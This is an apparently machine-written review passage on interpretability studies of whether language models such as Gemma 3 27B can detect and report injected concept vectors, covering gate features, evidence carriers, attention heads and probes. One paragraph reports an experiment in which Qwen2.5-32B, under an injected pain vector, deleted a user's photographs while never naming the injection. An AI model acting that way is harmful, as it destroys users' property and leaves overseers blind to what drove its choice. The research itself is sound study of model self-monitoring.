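*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (ICML 2026) directly tested which components matter for self-reports. Macar and colleagues ran most of the tests on Gemma 3 27B. They concluded that an injected vector activates a very large number of evidence carriers, which suppress a much smaller number of gate features that promote the answer "No". The leading gate is in layer 45. The paper and its appendices include no test for self-repair, so we can judge only from indirect evidence whether compensation distorts these findings.

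### What the model reports

The experiments used 500 concepts, including Lindsey's 50 words. Macar and colleagues added each concept's vector at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4, the setting at which the model most often both detected and named the concept. They asked Lindsey's question 100 times per concept. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, counted a reply as a detection only if it was coherent and affirmed that a thought had been injected.

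Gemma detected the injection in 38.2% of trials on average and gave no false positives in control trials numbered 1 to 10. Some higher trial numbers can produce false reports without an injection. For example, the words "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

Detection rates varied widely between concepts. Gemma detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic at 100%, and never detected 63 others, including silk and mirrors. An injection can still affect the reply when the model doesn't detect it. After an injection of "irony", the model denied noticing anything but compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

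Macar and colleagues also tested whether a single direction in the activations could explain these differences. They divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it rarely detected, and took the direction between the two groups' average activations. When they replaced the often-detected concepts' values along this direction with the other group's, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they left the values along this direction unchanged and swapped everything else, detection fell to 44.4%. This suggests that about as much of the signal lies outside the direction as along it.

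Another test injected the difference between two concept vectors, once in each direction. For 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, both directions triggered detection. A mechanism that responded linearly to a single direction could detect only one of the two. Gemma must therefore have some nonlinear way of responding to several kinds of disturbance, so it may have several partly interchangeable routes to a report.

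### One layer at a time

Macar and colleagues ablated components one at a time and found that ablating the layer-45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also copied one component's output at a time from an injected run into an uninjected one, and only the layer-45 MLP's output significantly raised detection.

About 62% of the detections remain when this MLP is ablated. Some of this may reflect how the experiment measures the loss. If ablating the layer lowered the margin between "yes" and "no" by 3 logits for every concept, detection would fall from 99.8% to 95% for a concept that started with a margin of 6, but from 50% to 5% for one that started with a margin of 0. For a concept that the model never detects, detection could not fall at all. Because Gemma's detection rates for many concepts are near 0% or 100%, even a large loss in logits could produce an average drop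 of only 14.8 points.

The detections that remain after layer 45 is ablated could also come from components that carry the signal alongside it in the intact model, or from backups that contribute more when it is ablated. Ablating one layer cannot distinguish between these cases.

Repair can also distort the comparison between layers. An earlier layer has more components after it that could make up for its loss, so the test tends to understate the importance of early layers. This could hide a contribution from layers 38 to 44. But layers 46 to 61 have even fewer components after them than layer 45 does and still matter less, so position alone is unlikely to explain the peak at layer 45.

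When Macar and colleagues repeated the tests on two other versions of Gemma, they estimated detection from the first token of the reply. They weighted each possible first token by how often replies beginning with it had counted as detections in ordinary injected trials. This method saves much computation, but it assumes that the first token predicts the rest of the reply as well after an ablation as it does without one. It would also miss detections in which the model begins with a denial and later corrects itself.

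### Why the attention result is weak evidence

Ablating any single attention layer had little effect on detection. Macar and colleagues say this fits either redundant circuits or a mechanism driven mainly by MLPs. Ruling out redundancy would require ablating several of the 24 post-injection attention layers together.

The way the vector is injected may also make attention less necessary. In Lindsey's version of the task, the vector still acts at the position where the model answers, so an MLP there can respond to it directly, without an attention head to bring the signal from earlier tokens. If detection survived even a complete ablation of attention, that would show only that detection does not need attention in this setup.

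Macar and colleagues also examined the 50 attention heads with the highest attribution scores. They trained a linear classifier to tell often-detected concepts from rarely detected ones, using the residual stream just before and just after each head added its output. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 ± 0.3 percentage points. This is also weak evidence against the heads' involvement, because a similar classifier separated the two groups with 75.6% balanced accuracy from the concept vectors alone. The information was already in the stream, so a head could use it, or pass it on in another form, without improving the classifier's accuracy.

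A different method, steering attribution, gives attention a larger role. It splits the effect of the injection among features without removing any of them. Let $s$ be the injection strength, $Y$ the output of interest and $A_f$ the activation of feature $f$. The importance of the feature is

$$NI_f = \frac{1}{\Delta Y}\int_0^s \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_f}\,\frac{\partial A_f}{\partial s'}\,ds'.$$

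The first factor in the integral is how strongly the output responds to the feature, and the second is how strongly the feature responds to the injection. A feature scores highly only if both are large. The integral adds up the product of the two as the injection grows from zero to full strength, and $\Delta Y$ is the total change in the output.

By this measure, attention layers 39 and 61 contribute strongly for several concepts, although ablating either one does little. Self-repair could explain this for layer 39. The derivatives include how later components respond to small changes, but fully replacing the layer's output could trigger a further response. Self-repair explains layer 61 less well because it is the last layer, so only its own MLP and the final normalisation can respond when its attention is ablated. A simpler explanation is that layer 61 matters for some concepts and the average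 over 500 concepts hides this.

As the injection gets stronger, the last position before the reply attends less to the marker at the start of the text and more to the injected tokens. But the same shift occurs for the 20 concepts that Gemma detects least often, so it does not determine whether the model reports anything. Macar and colleagues conclude that the role of attention remains unclear. On a different task, Zou and colleagues found sets of gate heads in the smaller Gemma 3 12B by selecting them jointly.

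### Gate features

The networks that imitate Gemma's MLPs and supply the features are called transcoders. The transcoder for each layer has about 262,000 features, and each feature writes in a fixed direction $w_f$. Macar and colleagues scored every feature by its direct effect on the answer:

$$\text{score}_f = \left(w_f \cdot \Delta u_{\text{Yes}-\text{No}}\right) \times A_f,$$

where $\Delta u_{\text{Yes}-\text{No}}$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises "Yes" relative to "No". The 200 features with the most negative scores became the candidate gate features.

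The leading gate, feature 9959 in layer 45, is most active in ordinary text just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "a resounding NO". Two other gates that Macar and colleagues studied closely, one in layer 45 and one in layer 50, weaken under injection in the same way.

"Ablating" a gate feature has an unusual meaning here. Setting the feature to zero would remove its push towards "No" and make a report more likely. Macar and colleagues instead restored the feature to its value from the uninjected run, which brings the default "No" back. In terms of a feature's current activation $F$ and its target $T$, they added

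$$\Delta = (T - F)\, w_f$$

to the MLP's output. For ablation, $T$ is the activation without an injection. For patching into an uninjected run, it is the activation with one.

Restoring the top-ranked gates to their usual values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name many concepts. Putting the weaker gate values from injected runs into uninjected runs produced false reports in up to 25.1% of trials. Both tests used 100 randomly chosen concepts.

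Replacing the whole layer-45 MLP lowered the detection rate by 14.8 points, to 24.2%, while jointly restoring gates across layers 45 to 61 lowered it by 29.4 points. Much of the detection that remained after the layer-45 MLP was replaced therefore seems to depend on gates in later layers. The comparison is inexact, because the two tests used different numbers of concepts and the layer test also changed features that are not gates.

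It is less clear whether these later gates normally contribute alongside layer 45 or act as backups for it. If the effects simply add up, restoring only the gates outside layer 45 should produce a drop of about 14.6 points. If the drop were much smaller, the later gates would matter mainly when layer 45 is disabled. The published test restored the gates in order of their scores, not by layer, so it doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

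### Evidence carriers

A single transcoder feature that reads the injected vector cannot weaken in both directions of injection, as the leading gate does. Macar and colleagues therefore looked for earlier features that each respond to one direction of disturbance. To count as an evidence carrier, a feature had to meet four conditions:

- its activation rises with injection strength
- its activation correlates with detection
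- its activation correlates with forced identification
- the direction it writes lowers the activation of the leading gates

They found about 441,000 such features, roughly 7% of all the transcoder features in layers 38 to 61. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms that is active when the concept is "granite". Others respond to many concepts and, in ordinary text, to interjections and changes of topic.

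Restoring a few of the top carriers to their uninjected values reduced detection modestly, while restoring all of them reduced it from 38.6% to 13.8%. In the six concepts that Macar and colleagues examined closely, this also raised the leading gate's activation from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Restoring just the top 5% raised it substantially. Restoring a control set of features with little connection to the gate had almost no effect.

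These results fit a threshold like the one in the made-up model with two carriers, where reports survive a partial loss even though the other carrier does not become more active. The tests do not show whether Gemma's remaining carriers also become more active after a loss. Finding out would require removing some carriers and measuring the activity of the rest.

Researchers can compare the gates and carriers using the four-run interaction formula from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' work on GPT-2, with the detection rate as the output. This rate is zero in runs without an injection.

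| | Gate features | Evidence carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Injected run, intact | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| Injected run, features restored | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Uninjected run, injected values added | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| Interaction | 4.3 points | 14.3 points |

The gates have a similar effect whether or not the rest of the network carries the signal, as expected of features close to the output. The carriers do much less on their own than alongside the rest of the injected signal. Neither group has the negative interaction that would suggest components outside it can do the same job. The interaction is only a rough guide because the formula uses percentages. If adding the carriers' values weakens "No" without making "Yes" win, the detection rate barely moves, and the interaction looks more positive than it would in logits. The formula also doesn't measure how much the members of a group back each other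 up.

### How the search favours late layers

How Macar and colleagues chose the gates partly determines where they found them. The score measures only direct effects, so a feature in layer 40 that made the decisive comparison and passed the result to layer 45 could score zero. Finding the gates in layers 45 to 61 is therefore not evidence that the decision takes place there.

The search for carriers has a similar bias. A feature can suppress a gate only if it comes before the gate, so the search could only find carriers that precede the gates they act on. The criteria therefore produce part of the apparent hierarchy of early carriers and late gates. The search can also miss backups, because the gate score multiplies a feature's direction by its activation, so a backup that is inactive in the intact network scores zero.

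Restoring the 200 features with the strongest push towards "Yes" to their uninjected values did not noticeably change detection, and adding their injected values to uninjected runs produced almost no reports. Macar and colleagues infer that these features do not drive the decision. But self-repair could produce the same result if later components made up for the missing push. The injection may also change some of these features only slightly, so restoring them would do little. A test that froze the later layers could separate these explanations.

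Zou and colleagues object more broadly that a transcoder is an approximation, so its features may not match the model's actual computation. They also criticise the reliance on a language model as judge and on attribution scores with a cut-off. The objection about transcoders is weaker for the causal tests than for the labels, because the formula for $\Delta$ changes only the chosen features' contribution and leaves the rest of the MLP's real output in place. But any signal the transcoder fails to capture also stays in place and could account for some of the detections that survive.

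### Evidence for the layer-45 account

The layer test identified layer 45 without using the direct-effect score. When Macar and colleagues moved the injection from layer 37 to layer 29, the layer-45 MLP still produced the largest drop. If the important layer were always a fixed distance after the injection, the peak should have moved to layer 37.

The patching results agree with the removal results. Only the layer-45 MLP significantly raised detection when its output was copied from an injected run into an uninjected one. If another MLP or attention layer had also written enough in the injected run to produce reports by itself, copying its output should have raised detection too. It is therefore unlikely that several layers are each sufficient in the intact network. The tests do not rule out a dormant backup, whose output in the injected run contains nothing to copy, or a group of layers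 that produces a report only when they act together.

Steering attribution also ranks layer 45 highest among the MLP layers, and its graph for the concept "bread" shows the leading gate as a prominent step between the injected vector and the answer. This method removes nothing, so it cannot trigger backup circuits. But it uses the same family of transcoders, so it is not a fully independent check on the features.

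Macar and colleagues also cite the base model, which has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant, as support. In this model, no single layer stands out and the leading gate responds much less to the injection. The layer result is weak evidence, because the base model reports detecting a thought in 42.3% of uninjected trials and about as often in injected ones. If the two kinds of run already give the same answers, swapping a component between them can change little. The weaker gate response is better evidence that the later training strengthened this circuit.

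OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, could first distinguish injected from uninjected trials after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Training on the preferred answers alone did not have the same effect.

### What the gates respond to

The gate tests show that these features affect the answer, but a feature that promotes "No" could do so for many kinds of questions. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) tested this possibility in 14 open models by injecting concept vectors while asking either whether the model had detected a thought or an unrelated question, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the injection moved both answers towards "Yes" by almost the same amount, although individual models differed widely in both directions.

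Sridharan found that an injection tends to shrink whatever preference the model starts with. In a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, it also pushed answers strongly towards "No" on questions where the answer is obviously yes. Suppressing a "No" gate would push answers towards "Yes", so it cannot explain this result. Normalisation could explain it by diluting the original content, which shrinks preferences for both "Yes" and "No". But such a general loss of confidence does not easily explain why Gemma always detects garlic and never detects silk.

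In a reply to the post, a co-author of *Latent Introspection* objects that Sridharan left the injection on while the model answered, which adds noise to the logits. The objection also applies to Lindsey's original design. It would be useful to measure the leading gate while the model answers the unrelated questions. If the injection weakens the gate just as much on those questions, the gate is part of a general mechanism for saying no.

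A gate that responds specifically to questions about the model's state might still respond to things other than injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The carriers and gates may therefore detect something unusual without distinguishing its source.

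### Signs of other routes

Two interventions made Gemma report injections far more often. One removes the model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. At injection strength 2, removing this direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. Removing a random direction of the same size did not have this effect.

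The layer-45 MLP remained the most important component after this change, and the leading gate still weakened under injection. The refusal direction therefore seems to be a source of denial separate from the gate. In the ordinary model, some evidence of an injection may reach the later layers but be too weak to overcome both the gate and the refusal direction. If so, an ablation that removed some of that evidence would not change the report.

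Some carriers also correlated less with detection after the refusal direction was removed. Macar and colleagues suggest that removing it may have opened other channels for the evidence. If so, the removal may only have made an existing route strong enough to affect the answer. Such a route would not necessarily be a backup, meaning a component that responds to the loss of another.

The other intervention adds one fixed vector to the output of the layer-29 MLP on every trial. Macar and colleagues trained this bias vector on 400 concepts. The training target was the correct report in trials with an injection and a denial in trials without one. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and produced no false positives. It also helped when the injection came after layer 29, so it does not work only by changing how the model first receives the injected vector.

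In this case, steering attribution shows a much smaller role for the leading gate, which the bias vector already suppresses. More of the effect passes through features in layers 58 to 61, including attention features absent from the earlier graph. Macar and colleagues saw this for all 28 concepts they tested. In the graph for "bread", one path runs from a food feature at the injection layer through question-and-answer features to a layer-60 feature that usually precedes an affirmative reply.

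The model still answered no in uninjected trials, so a constant push towards "Yes" cannot explain the result. Some other part of the network must have distinguished injected from uninjected trials while the leading gate was largely disabled. Macar and colleagues describe the vector as bypassing the gate, but also as mainly amplifying existing components. Both could be true if the late route exists in the ordinary model but contributes little while the gate works.

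That is how a backup would behave, but the training may have given these late features a new function. The vector also made the model worse at recognising replies that someone else had written for it (the rate fell from 36.3% to 16.1%), so it did not improve self-monitoring in general. An experimenter could test for a backup by leaving out the vector, freezing the gates at the same value in injected and uninjected runs, and checking whether the late features begin to carry more of the signal.

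## Do attention heads carry the signal to the report?

In Gemma 3 27B, detection barely changed when researchers ablated any single attention layer. But in three smaller models, Zou and colleagues could switch reports on or off by swapping the outputs of 32 attention heads. Attention layers that back each other up could explain the disagreement, but so could several differences between the two experiments.

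### A task that requires attention

In Zou and colleagues' task, the model must name which of ten marked positions received a concept vector, or answer "none". Each position is a labelled word, as in "TOKEN 4: visualize". The experimenters take whichever of the eleven possible answers has the highest logit at the first output position, so no second model has to grade the reply, and the tested model cannot infer the answer from text it has already written.

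They inject the vector at layer 3 in Qwen3-4B and layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B (counting from zero), because the models located it most accurately there. They never inject it at the position where the model answers, so the answer can depend on the injection only if attention heads move the signal there. The open questions are which heads matter and whether they do more than deliver the signal.

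| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, average of six labelling schemes | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None" without an injection, same average | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Right position, labels 0 to 9 in order | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Same labels, random vector | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Same labels, concept word in the text and no injection | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

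Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The six schemes use digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled. Llama's results need the most caution, because it answered "none" in only 13% of uninjected trials with shuffled digits.

The last two rows are controls. When the experimenters wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting its vector, the models rarely picked it out, and they did about as well with an unrelated word, so they were not just looking for a word that seemed out of place. Random vectors of the same length did not make the models report positions more often than with no injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what was injected and not to just any large disturbance.

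Their selection of concepts exaggerates this contrast. They tested nearly every English word in each model's vocabulary, retested the best 3,000, and used the top 300 in the experiments, but they did not filter the random vectors. They also sampled 100 words from the bottom 300 of those 3,000. With these words and ordered digits, Qwen found the right position in 1.7% of trials, Llama in 21.0%, and Gemma in 18.3%, so in Qwen a weak concept vector did little better than a random one.

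### Learning which heads to swap

The gate heads are attention heads, whereas the gate features in Gemma 3 27B are in its MLPs. Zou and colleagues searched for the heads in the layers where trials that end in a position report begin to separate from trials that end in "none". These were layers 17 to 23 in Qwen, 13 to 16 in Llama and 21 to 28 in Gemma.

They selected the heads as a group, with a mask that assigns each head $h$ a value $m_h$ of 0 or 1. To switch reports on, they start from an uninjected run and set the head's output at the last position of the prompt to

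$$z_h = z_h^{\text{clean}} + m_h\,(z_h^{\text{inj}} - z_h^{\text{clean}}).$$

A head with $m_h = 1$ takes its value from the injected run, and the others keep their own. This is denoising. A separate mask for switching reports off does the reverse, which is noising. Each mask is learned in three repeated steps:

1. Every candidate head has a score, and the 32 heads with the highest scores swap their outputs.
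2. The model runs with these swaps, and the experimenters compute how strongly it prefers a position to "none".
3. They adjust the scores to raise this preference for one mask and to lower it for the other.

The preference in the second step is

$$d = \tau \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{o_j/\tau}\Big) - o_{\text{none}},$$

where $o_j$ is the logit of position $j$ and $\tau$ is 0.1. With so small a $\tau$, the first term is close to the highest of the ten position logits. A choice of exactly 32 heads does not vary smoothly, so the third step treats it as if it did, a trick called a straight-through estimator. Only the scores change during training, not the model.

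A mask can keep a head that has no effect when swapped alone, because training rewards the heads' joint effect. The table shows how often each model reported a position, right or wrong, on concepts and words not used in training.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| No injection, gate heads at injected values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
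| Injection | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Injection, gate heads at uninjected values | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

The 32 heads are 3 to 4% of each model's heads, but a quarter of the heads in the searched layers of Llama and Gemma and a seventh in Qwen. On validation data, the learned sets had larger effects than random sets of the same size from the same layers. This difference appeared only as the sets grew from 16 to 32 heads, so the effect does not seem to depend on just a few heads.

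The mask that switches reports on and the mask that switches them off share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 18 in Gemma. By chance, they would share about 5 in Qwen and 8 in the other two. Many heads therefore matter in both directions, as expected if each head adds its own contribution. The heads that appear in only one mask could belong to AND or OR arrangements. But several sets of heads may work almost equally well, in which case a cut-off at 32 heads would be arbitrary about which ones it included in each mask.

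An attention head's output can change because the head attends to different positions or because the positions it attends to contain something different. When Zou and colleagues removed the change in content from the gate heads, which switch reports on, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 4.4% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 13.9% in Gemma. Removing the change in attention lowered accuracy only to 38.8% in Qwen and 74.1% in Gemma. The gate heads in these two models therefore mainly bring altered content to the answering position. In Llama, both removals had much smaller effects.

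### Router heads

Zou and colleagues also tested every head in each model individually, replacing its value during an injected run with its value from an uninjected one. Swapping most heads hardly changed accuracy. The largest drops came from two heads in layer 24 of Qwen, one in layer 17 of Llama and two in layer 29 of Gemma. Zou and colleagues call these router heads because they help determine which position the model names. In each model, the router heads are in the layer just after the range searched for gate heads.

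Under injection, the router heads attend more to the token right after the altered word, not to the word itself. Some earlier head must therefore have copied a trace of the vector to that token. Neither search could have found that head, because both changed outputs only at the last position of the prompt.

Forcing the router heads to attend to the token after a different word usually changed the answer to match in Qwen and Llama. Qwen named the new position in 63% of trials and the injected one in 2%, and Llama did so in 70% and 4%. Gemma named the new position in 36% of trials and the injected one in 28%, and with ordered digits it still named the injected position more often. Gemma probably has other heads that carry information about the position.

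### Combining signals from two positions

To separate the roles of the gate heads and the router heads, Zou and colleagues replaced both groups' outputs in a run without an injection. The gate heads' new outputs came from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' from a run with an injection at a different position.

| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
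| Position from the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Position from the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The answer clearly follows the position from the router heads' run. Llama was no more likely to give the position from the gate heads' run than any other, so its gate heads seem to supply no usable information about where the vector is.

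The router heads, however, have little effect without the gate heads. When the gate heads were held at their uninjected values during an injected run, giving the router heads their injected outputs instead of their uninjected ones raised position reports by only 6 to 8 percentage points. With the router heads intact but not the gate heads, Qwen, for example, reported a position in 23.7% of trials, compared with 62.3% when both groups were intact.

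In Gemma, the gate heads also act partly through the two router heads. Giving the gate heads their injected values in an uninjected run raised position reports from 12.2% to 62.6% when the router heads could change in response, but only to 42.7% when the router heads were frozen at their uninjected values. About two-fifths of the effect therefore passed through the router heads. In Llama, freezing the single router head made almost no difference.

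### Why the gate heads look idle one at a time

None of the gate heads stood out in the single-head test, although swapping 32 together changed most answers. Either backup or the simple addition of small effects could produce this pattern. Switching the gate heads off lowered position reports by 35 to 57 points, depending on the model. Divided equally among 32 heads, that is 1 to 2 points each, which is easy to overlook beside the effects of the router heads.

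Looking only at the model's top answer can also hide small contributions. Suppose a position leads "none" by 3 logits and each of the 32 heads contributes 0.15 to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.85 and the same answer, even though no other head backs it up. Removing all 32 turns the lead into a deficit of 1.8, and the model answers "none".

Comparing noising with denoising gives a further hint about whether components outside the chosen set could do the same job. If they could, removing the signal from the gate heads should matter less than adding it to them. Removal mattered slightly more in all three models. In Gemma, for example, removal lowered the result by 57 points and addition raised it by 50. The comparison is rough, because each number came from a different set of heads, one tuned by training for removal and the other for addition.

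Llama provides better evidence of alternative routes. Zou and colleagues took the heads that switch reports on and subtracted the changes the injection had made to their outputs. Accuracy fell to 1.4% in Qwen and 2.6% in Gemma, but only from 69.3% to 49.8% in Llama. Llama can therefore often find the vector without these heads. Other heads may have taken over, or may have been contributing all along.

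### Does the model normally use these heads?

Llama and Gemma each offer about $10^{30}$ ways to choose 32 heads from the 128 candidates, so a search might find a combination that changes the answer through an unusual mechanism. Every swapped value comes from a real run, but no real run combines injected values in some heads with uninjected values in others. The training for switching reports on was also somewhat artificial, since it forced the router heads to attend to the token after the injected word.

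Training for better reports can make a model use new routes, as the bias vector trained for Gemma 3 27B may have done. A mask is more limited than such a vector because it only determines which existing outputs to swap and cannot add a signal.

Zou and colleagues learned the masks using ordered digits as labels, and the selected heads moved the answers in the expected direction under all five other labelling schemes. When they widened the search in Gemma to layers 12 to 27, at least 27 of the 32 heads in each mask still came from layers 21 to 27, which contain fewer than half the candidate heads. These results make it unlikely that the masks just fit quirks of the training prompts. They do not show that the model normally uses the route through these heads, because an artificial route could produce equally consistent results.

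Unpatched runs are more informative on this point. In these runs, the altered content in the gate heads' outputs changes 1.5 to 2.9 times as much for concepts the models locate accurately as for those they locate poorly. The changes at the earlier positions are only slightly larger for the accurately located concepts, but the heads' attention picks them out better. The same comparison for heads outside the masks would show whether this difference is specific to the gate heads.

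### Why the layer test in Gemma 3 27B found little

The most important difference is probably where the vector acts. In Lindsey's setup, it also acts at the position where the model answers, so an MLP there can read it without an attention head moving it there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* builds on this setup and doesn't state the exact range of tokens, but its results are consistent with the same range. Macar and colleagues measured the evidence carriers at the last token of the prompt and found them most common right after the injection, as expected if the vector was already present at that token.

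Ablating attention could then have little effect even if no layer had a backup. The layer-45 MLP, which mattered most in that model, could do its step in either setup once the signal reached the answering position. Zou and colleagues did not study how MLPs process the signal, so the two accounts may describe successive steps of one mechanism.

The injection depth also differs. The gate heads of Gemma 3 12B lie between 44% and 58% of the way through the network. In the 62-layer model, this range corresponds roughly to layers 27 to 36, before the main injection at layer 37. If the larger model has similar heads at similar depths, the vector was added too late to affect them. However, Macar and colleagues also injected at layer 29, before most of this range, and single attention layers still had little effect.

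The heads could also be spread over too many layers for a single-layer test to detect them. In Gemma 3 12B, no layer contains more than 7 of the 32 heads that switch reports off when set to their uninjected values. If all 32 contributed equally, those 7 would account for about 12 points of the drop. A similar loss in Gemma 3 27B would have stood out, since the largest drop from any single layer there was only slightly bigger. The spread can therefore explain the result by itself only if the heads' contributions are spread more widely in the larger model. Otherwise, later components must compensate, or attention must matter less in that setup.

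Finally, the two studies count different things as a report. Macar and colleagues had a language model grade whole replies, and the vector probably kept acting while the tested model wrote them, so a model that lost the signal at its first word might have recovered it later. Their yes-or-no question is also more easily affected by the general loss of confidence described in *Introspection or entropy?*, which can make "yes" more likely but cannot help a model choose the right position out of ten.

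Redundancy remains possible, but these experiments don't establish it. The evidence for parallel routes comes from different models (Llama and Gemma 3 12B) and a different task. Nobody has reported ablating several attention layers of Gemma 3 27B together on the self-report question.

### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would ask Gemma 3 27B Lindsey's question with the vector added at the answering position. The experimenter would replace the output of each later attention layer at that position with its output from a run without the injection, first one layer at a time and then all layers together. The experimenter would then measure the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" at the first word of the answer, which would show even small losses.

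| Explanation | One attention layer | All later attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is unnecessary here | Little loss | Little loss |
| Many layers each add a little | Small losses | About the sum of the single losses |
| Layers can replace each other | Little loss | Much more than the sum |

A large joint loss would still need a follow-up, because a threshold in a later MLP could also make it exceed the sum of the individual losses. Freezing that MLP's response would help distinguish this threshold effect from backup between heads.

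The experimenter should then repeat the test with the vector confined to earlier tokens. Swapping all later attention outputs must now abolish the report, because only attention can carry the signal from those tokens to the answer. If swapping the outputs of some single layers now had large effects, the position of the vector would explain much of the disagreement. If each single-layer swap still had little effect, the signal would have to travel through many layers even when attention has to carry it.

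Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design would suit this second test because they remove the vector before asking the question. According to *Latent introspection and other open source introspection*, their post about the experiments, they measure only the probability of a single next token and don't sample a reply. The design keeps the yes-or-no question but forces the model to rely on attention. Learning a mask in that setup would show whether gate heads also exist when the model only has to say that something changed, not where.

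## Why can a signal be readable in the activations but missing from the report?

The experiments in the last two sections changed something inside the network, so later components may have responded to the change. A probe only reads the activations, so it leaves no ablation for later components to repair. But finding the first layer where a probe can read the signal doesn't show where the report arises, because probes often find a clear signal in models that report nothing.

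### What a probe can locate

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* followed OLMo 3 32B through its training. The experimenters added a vector with four times the norm of the residual stream there to one of nine numbered sentences at layer 0, then asked the model which sentence had changed. They also trained a probe to find the sentence from layer 24 activations at the position where the model answers. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a very early stage, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance level. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy had barely changed, at 99.1%, but the model's had risen to 89.6%.

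The trace does not depend on training. The same probe setting gave 37.2% before the first training step. In networks with random weights, after an injection eight times the length of the stream, a probe found the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. The text contained no question about the sentence. Attention copies some of any disturbance to later positions, whatever the weights are. When the experimenters blocked attention from the altered sentence, the trace at later positions disappeared.

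The probes in the training study also had an advantage over the model, because each learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had to answer without any. A probe can therefore use any differences that happen to separate the nine cases, so its success does not show that the network uses any of them.

The network may also use a signal for something other than the report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with an injected pain vector, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness vector. Yet it never named the injected pain in any of the 2,880 trials where it could have.

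### Ferrara's null result

The broadest negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered existing activations, for instance by zeroing or scaling them, rather than injecting concepts. Most of these interventions were at layer 16. Ferrara then asked each model whether its computation had changed and compared its answers with those from runs without an intervention.

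Across 508 such pairs, the eight models together reported changes no more often after an intervention than without one. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, also took a larger test with 11,216 pairs. Their reports distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. In the smaller test, both models gave nearly constant answers. Qwen denied any change in every readable reply, while Mistral reported one in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of unaltered ones.

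Ferrara trained probes only for Qwen and Mistral. At layer 16, the probes detected altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and at several later layers they made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. That is plausible, but the probes used activations averaged over all positions in the prompt, so they would have succeeded even if the signal had stayed at earlier tokens and never reached the position where the model answers.

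Zeroing an activation is an ablation, so later components may have repaired some of the damage before the model answered. The repair cannot have removed all evidence of the zeroing, since the probes could still detect it in late layers, but it could have removed the part that mattered for the report.

One model's replies did carry some information. Ferrara also asked how confident the models were. Qwen always answered "no", but its average confidence in that answer was 0.858 in unaltered runs and 0.620 in altered ones. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647, though this was the largest of eight estimates and may be somewhat inflated. The drop in confidence also need not mean that Qwen detected the change, because an intervention that made it less sure of everything would have the same effect.

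To check that the test could detect a report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report changes in its activations. The copy correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, and the altered runs used directions absent from its training. But the intervention replaced the activations of the first three tokens with a random direction, which differs from the changes in the main test and is probably more conspicuous.

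### Why other studies find reports

Other experimenters get frequent and accurate reports from models of similar size. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of ten sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time. The table compares the main studies, with injection strengths given as multiples of the stream's length where the studies allow this.

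| Study | Intervention | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Altered activations, mostly at layer 16 | Did anything change? | Chance |
| *All Quiet on the Neural Front* | Pain vector in middle layers, strength 0.3 to 1.5 | What changed? | Almost never "pain" |
| Hahami and colleagues | Vector at layer 2, strength about 2 | Which of ten sentences? | 88% correct |
| *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* | Vector at layer 0 or 6, strength 4 | Which of nine sentences? | 89.6% or 37.7% correct |
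| Lederman and Mahowald | Concept vector at layer 30 | Is there an injected thought? | 53.9% "yes" in Qwen3-235B |

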